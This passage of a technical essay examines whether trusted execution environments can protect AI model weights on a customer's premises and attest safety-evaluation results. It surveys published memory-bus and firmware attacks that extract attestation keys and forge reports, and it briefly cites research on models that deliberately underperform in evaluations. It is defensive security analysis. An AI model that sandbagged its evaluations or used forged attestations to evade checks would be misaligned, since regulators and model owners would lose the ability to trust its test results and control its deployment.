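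Leaving the score out of the signed data would make the signature nearly useless. The report would contain 13 whatever the score was, so anyone could attach a better one. Schnabl and colleagues say their attestation covers the result, but in their paper's pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, and publishes the result separately. Anyone who implements the protocol should add the result to the signed data.

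If all the checks pass, the regulator knows, without seeing the weights, that a genuine TEE ran the approved software on particular weights and a particular test and got this score. If the evaluator shows the regulator the questions in confidence, the regulator can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the report. The evaluator should add a random value before hashing. Otherwise, the laboratory could guess a short question and check its guess against the published hash.

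The regulator can't conclude that the test was good, or that the model would behave the same way outside a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. The laboratory might also have tested many versions and published only the best result. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a developer that did this with 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. To detect this, the regulator needs a log of every run, including failed runs.

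*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also points out that the signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a regulator can choose which attestation to trust. But each extra chip gets a copy of the weights and the questions, and a thief needs to break only one chip to steal both.

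#### Is the tested model the one in use?

A signed test result doesn't show whether the laboratory later sells the same model, unless the deployed model also runs in a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues describe how to link the test result to the deployed model.

1. The server's TEE downloads the test's attestation from the public log and includes it in its own report.
2. The laboratory loads the weights. The TEE hashes them, compares the hash with the one in the test's attestation, and shuts down if they differ.
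3. The user checks the report and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The TEE returns the answer with a signed statement that covers the weights, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

The server in the customer's data centre could do this with few changes, because its loader already reads every block of the weights. It would need to hash them only once after each start, as *Trusted Model Environment* proposes.

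The comparison is less clear if the laboratory tested a compressed copy. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* can prove that an approved program made a compressed 4-bit copy from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU, though part of that gap may come from other differences between the setups. A regulator should therefore prefer a test of the exact file that users will get.

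The same weights can also behave differently with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), with a safety filter switched off, or with an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour). None of these changes the hash of the main weights. *Trusted Model Environment* also attests the system prompt and the adapter. For the laboratory's model, the regulator would also want the filter and its settings in the signed statements from both the test and the customer's server.

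## Does the check hold against someone who has the machine?

The laboratory wants to keep its customer out of the server, but the server is in his building and he employs the guards. He also has the processor that signs the server's attestation reports. He can open the server, change its memory modules and attach equipment to it, and he can practise first on an identical server that nobody is watching. A cloud provider could do the same, but it would risk its business with every other client.

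### What the makers include and exclude

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all promise protection from the host's software. AMD's design assumes a hypervisor that can read and write any memory on the host, choose which physical memory a VM gets, and pause or copy the VM at will. Among the threats, NVIDIA lists an administrator who reads the VM's memory, an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools.

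They make no such promise about someone who attacks the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) contains the phrase "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), about the same attack, refers to the company's "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". NVIDIA's list of exclusions ends with "side channels, or physical attack", even though its architecture is for proprietary models on a customer's premises. (A side channel is an indirect leak, for instance through timing.)

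According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's threat model doesn't assume that a cloud company will run the hypervisor honestly, but it does assume that the company won't tap the memory bus or open the chip in the hardware it hosts. The laboratory's customer both runs the hypervisor and hosts the hardware, so the laboratory would have to trust him not to tap the bus or open the chip.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, protected memory against hardware attackers who tried to read it, change it or put back old contents. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that the server version protects only against reading, and only if the attacker sees the encrypted data only once. It doesn't protect against someone who watches the data as it changes. Intel first published this paper in March 2021, more than three years before the first of the attacks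 described below.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* (2026) that many applications nevertheless use server TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. The laboratory's plan has the same gap.

### What encrypted memory gives away

Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same encrypted value until the key changes. Suppose 0 encrypts to 58 and 1 encrypts to 13 at one address. If a program writes 0, 1, 1, 0 there, someone watching the traffic between the processor and the memory sees 58, 13, 13, 58. He can tell without the key that the first and last values are equal. If he also knows that the program writes only 0s and 1s and started with 0, he can work out all four values.

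This reveals little about long stretches of random data, but some programs process a secret key in small pieces that each have only a few possible values. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers deterministic encryption a major root cause of the physical attacks disclosed in 2025.

Some attacks also use aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same physical location in memory. The processor blocks the host from using one address but not the other, so the host can still access the encrypted data stored there.

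### Four attacks on memory

Researchers published four physical attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025.

| Attack | Systems attacked | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | False attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | An SGX key used for attestation, and false attestation on SEV-SNP |
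| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

BadRAM uses a memory module that reports a false size, which creates memory aliases. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) say in *BadRAM* that an attacker needs access to the module only once. AMD rates the flaw as medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. Intel's server TEEs already checked for aliases, and AMD's firmware now does so when the server boots. The firmware records the check's completion in the attestation report, so the laboratory can insist on it.

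Battering RAM gets around that check by creating the aliases later, while the server is running. It worked on AMD machines with up-to-date firmware. According to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, the attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed despite the fixes for BadRAM. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no mitigation, again because the attack is outside its threat model.

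WireTap only reads the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack uses readily available second-hand electronics. Among Intel's servers, WireTap and Battering RAM affected only those with third-generation Xeons. Both attacks worked on the older DDR4 memory, so a laboratory could have hoped to avoid them by insisting on a machine with newer memory.

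TEE.fail removed that hope by reading DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected too. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 and say that a hobbyist could do the same. Their figure excludes skilled labour, but it is tiny compared with the value of a model that a laboratory would take this much trouble to protect.

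The results differed on AMD's machines. Intel's design keeps attestation keys in main memory, as Sakurai notes, whereas a separate security processor signs AMD's reports. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that the OpenSSL library was using inside a confidential VM. They succeeded despite Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest chips that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop a probe on the memory bus.

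An AMD server in the customer's building is therefore not safe either. The laboratory's loader uses a private key to decrypt the data key it receives from the broker. A customer who recorded the broker's reply and extracted that private key could decrypt the data key and then the weights. Using the private key only once may not prevent this, because Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to get the Intel key.

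### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker who opens one machine can read the secrets on that machine. If he extracts its attestation key, he no longer needs a TEE. He can use a laptop to write a report containing the approved measurement, the newest firmware version, the laboratory's nonce and the hash of his own public key, and sign it with the extracted key. The laboratory's checks all succeed, including the one that ties the report to the connection, because the attacker chooses the report data.

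Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully patched Intel machine with a status of "UpToDate". They used the key to certify attestation keys that no genuine quoting enclave had made, and signed whatever SGX and TDX reports they wanted.

Suppose the laboratory has 50 customers and releases the model's decryption key to any genuine Intel chip that runs the approved software. One dishonest customer buys a second-hand server and extracts its attestation key, without ever touching the server that the laboratory inspected. He already has the encrypted weights on his disk, so one forged report gets him the model. If he sells the extracted key, the buyers can do the same to every other laboratory with such a policy. One broken chip is useful in a diversion attack for the same reason, but here the attacker doesn't have to keep the chip running.

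The same forger could sign a result for a safety evaluation that never took place, with any score he chose.

Verifiers keep accepting forged reports until the maker revokes the stolen key. Someone first has to notice the theft and report it, and Sakurai warns that the maker may then take time to act. A forged report has a valid signature, and a customer who stole the key has no reason to tell Intel. The laboratory's best clue may be in its own log, which could show one chip apparently requesting keys from two places or restarting unusually often.

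### How far GPU attestation was affected

Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications built on Dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

This attack targeted the CPU and didn't require breaking the GPU. The laboratory's defence against a borrowed GPU depends on the CPU's report and the measured software in the VM. An attacker who can forge that report can include the hash of any GPU's evidence in it, and he needn't run the measured software. He can steal the model without owning a GPU, because the broker sends the data key to his laptop, where he can decrypt the weights.

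### Firmware flaws and how updates restore trust

Some attacks don't require opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, review several recent ones against AMD's chips.

- EntrySign exploits weak cryptography in AMD's update mechanism to load an attacker's own microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor.
- RMPocalypse lets a hypervisor tamper with the table that records which memory belongs to which VM, at the moment when the processor sets the table up.
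- Fabricked, the flaw that let a host turn on debugging after attestation, misdirects data inside the processor during startup.
- StackWarp corrupts a VM's data or changes which instructions it runs next.

Hypervisors can also watch encrypted memory for repeated values, without any probe. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding blocks this on recent chips, and a VM can be set not to run without it. Intel's TDX also has side-channel problems. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites research on cache attacks and on single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a VM after each instruction to observe what it does.

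Makers can repair many such flaws with new firmware or microcode. The repair restores a distant verifier's trust in five steps, known as TCB recovery:

1. AMD publishes a corrected version with a higher security version number.
2. The customer installs it and commits to it, so that he can't go back.
3. The chip derives a new attestation key for that version, and AMD supplies a certificate for it.
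4. The laboratory raises the minimum version in its policy.
5. The broker refuses any server that still reports an older version.

Step 3 protects the laboratory if someone stole the old key. AMD derives the keys from a chain of hashes that starts at a secret root seed in the chip. We can show this with the toy hash from earlier, which joins a number to itself and takes the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the root seed is 11. Then 1111 leaves 44, the secret for version 3. Next, 4444 leaves 79, the secret for version 2, and 7979 leaves 25, the secret for version 1.

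Firmware version 2 receives the secret 79. It can compute version 1's secret, 25, but with a real hash function it couldn't work backwards to version 3's secret, 44. An attacker who breaks version 2 can therefore sign as version 1 or 2, and requiring at least version 3 stops him. If he learns the root seed, he can compute all three secrets, and no minimum version stops him.

Shen and Qin extracted that root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Other researchers had obtained such seeds in 2021 by disturbing the processor's voltage, which usually requires opening the case. Shen and Qin's attack requires administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, and the laboratory's customer has both. The customer can install old, flawed firmware to get the seed, then return to the newest version and forge reports for any version.

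Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April, and have published their code. Their suggested fixes for the seed would change the chip's permanent boot code, its fuses or how it derives its keys. A Milan server already in use can't get a new root seed, so a previous owner could still have a copy of the current one. The laboratory should refuse all Milan chips, which is easy because the intermediate certificate identifies the product family.

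The laboratory could add three lines to its sample policy:

```
chip family:         not Milan
memory alias check:  completed at boot
ciphertext hiding:   required
```

TCB recovery also can't protect secrets that the customer stole before the update, and it doesn't help a model owner who never raises the minimum. It doesn't fix the flaw behind TEE.fail either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine. An update would give the server a new certification key, but a customer who still had the server could extract that key too.

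### A list of approved chips

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors in places known to be secure. This stops most thieves who have a stolen key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to one chip. In the example with 50 customers, the second-hand server's identifier wouldn't be on the laboratory's list, so the broker would refuse the forged report.

The laboratory's policy already has such a list, containing chips C1 and C2, but both chips are in the customer's building. If the customer extracts a key from C1, his forged reports will carry an approved identifier. The list protects the laboratory against everyone except the people who have physical access to the approved machines, and the laboratory has to trust those people not to open the case.

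Someone may also have extracted an approved machine's keys before it entered service. Sakurai suggests that an organisation reset the platform's keys before putting a server into service, where the chip allows this. Buying new servers directly from the manufacturer also reduces the risk.

### Proof of who manages the machine

A model owner that rents thousands of servers can't inspect every chip. TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, lets a data centre's operator vouch for its machines.

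1. The operator reads the chip's identifier from evidence that the maker has signed.
2. It issues a certificate for that identifier, signed under its own root key.
3. When the server attests itself, the verifier makes its usual checks and then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the operator's certificate.
4. If the operator sells the server or suspects an attack, it revokes the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

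The extra check took about 5 ms in Sakurai's tests on an Intel TDX machine at Google and an SGX machine at Microsoft. The tool also handles AMD and Arm chips, though Sakurai had to use an emulator for Arm.

Several similar schemes exist. The drawbacks in the table are Sakurai's, except for TEE Anchor's, and a rival's inventor may be a harsh judge.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
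|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD certifies that the machine's key belongs to a cloud provider | Works only on AMD's chips, and only for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on Intel's chips |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through a security chip (TPM) tied to the TEE | A TPM signature takes 300–550 ms, and TPMs have flaws of their own |
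| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a shared register | Members must gather evidence, sometimes by visiting the machine, and vote on each entry |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the verifier chooses to trust | Shows that the organisation registered the chip, not where the chip is now |

The certificate contains an identifier but no measurement of location, so Sakurai overstates the check by writing that a verifier can confirm the machine is in a place where physical attacks are infeasible. If a thief carried the server out of the data centre, the certificate would remain valid until somebody revoked it. Sakurai's threat model also excludes anyone who can physically reach the organisation's machines.

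That exclusion covers the customer, who is the person the laboratory worries about. A certificate signed by the customer would prove only that the customer has the server, which the laboratory already knows. The scheme becomes useful if an independent company keeps the server in a locked room and signs the certificate. The laboratory then has to trust that company's guards, technicians and certificate key, and the customer has to let his records leave the building. An outside evaluator who rents a server from a large cloud provider could use the scheme more easily, provided the laboratory trusts that provider.

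Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor prevents relay attacks on attested TLS, since a thief would need physical access to steal the server's private key. This leaves out bugs in the workload, which can leak a key over the network, so a model owner who uses TEE Anchor should still bind each attestation report to its connection.

### Better memory encryption

Chip makers could remove the weakness. SGX on PCs mixed a changing value into the encryption, so writing the same data twice gave different results. It also kept a tree of counters and checks to detect altered or old data. The processor had to fetch parts of this tree from memory along with the data, which slowed it down.

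Chuang and colleagues say that the new design raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level of the old tree multiplied the memory it could protect by eight. The old tree would therefore need four more levels to protect 1 TB, because three would multiply the memory by only 512. Each memory access could then need up to four more fetches, except for values already in the processor's cache.

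Intel's newer servers can store a short check value with each piece of memory, which helps against aliasing. But a check value doesn't hide repeated data, so an attacker who only reads the bus can still learn from the repetition.

De Meulemeester and Wilke say two remedies are sound in principle. One is strong cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned for this purpose. The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor. This makes the memory much harder to tap, but the package limits how much there is and the owner can't add more. GPUs like the H100 already have their memory in the package, but the weights still pass through the CPU's memory on their way there, and so does the key.

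With better encryption, the laboratory would again need to trust only the chip maker, not the customer or a guard. Sakurai thinks that, as of 2026, waiting for such a fix is unrealistic, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

### Sealed servers

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all require someone to put a device between a memory module and its socket. A case that nobody can open secretly would therefore make these attacks much harder.

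A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened the case, but only when an inspector looks at it. If the inspector comes once a month, the customer could have the weights for weeks before anyone notices. A tamper-responding case is better for the laboratory because its sensors cut the power or erase the keys when someone opens it. Banks keep their most important keys in small devices that work this way. A server with eight GPUs is harder to enclose because it is much bigger and needs cables and a lot of cooling air.

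The CPU's attestation report has no field for the state of the case. The laboratory's broker would also need a signed message from the case's controller and a way to confirm that the controller belongs to this server. Otherwise the customer could present a message from a different, intact case.

The laboratory would also have to seal the server before the customer receives it, because BadRAM requires access to a memory module only once. The laboratory would then have to trust the maker of the case, the people who assembled and delivered the server, and whoever inspects it. For the most dangerous models, RAND's conditions require physical protection anyway.

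The customer may object to having a locked computer in his building, supplied by a company he doesn't fully trust, with his confidential records inside. If a memory module failed, he couldn't replace it himself, and the model would stay off until the laboratory sent someone authorized to open the case.
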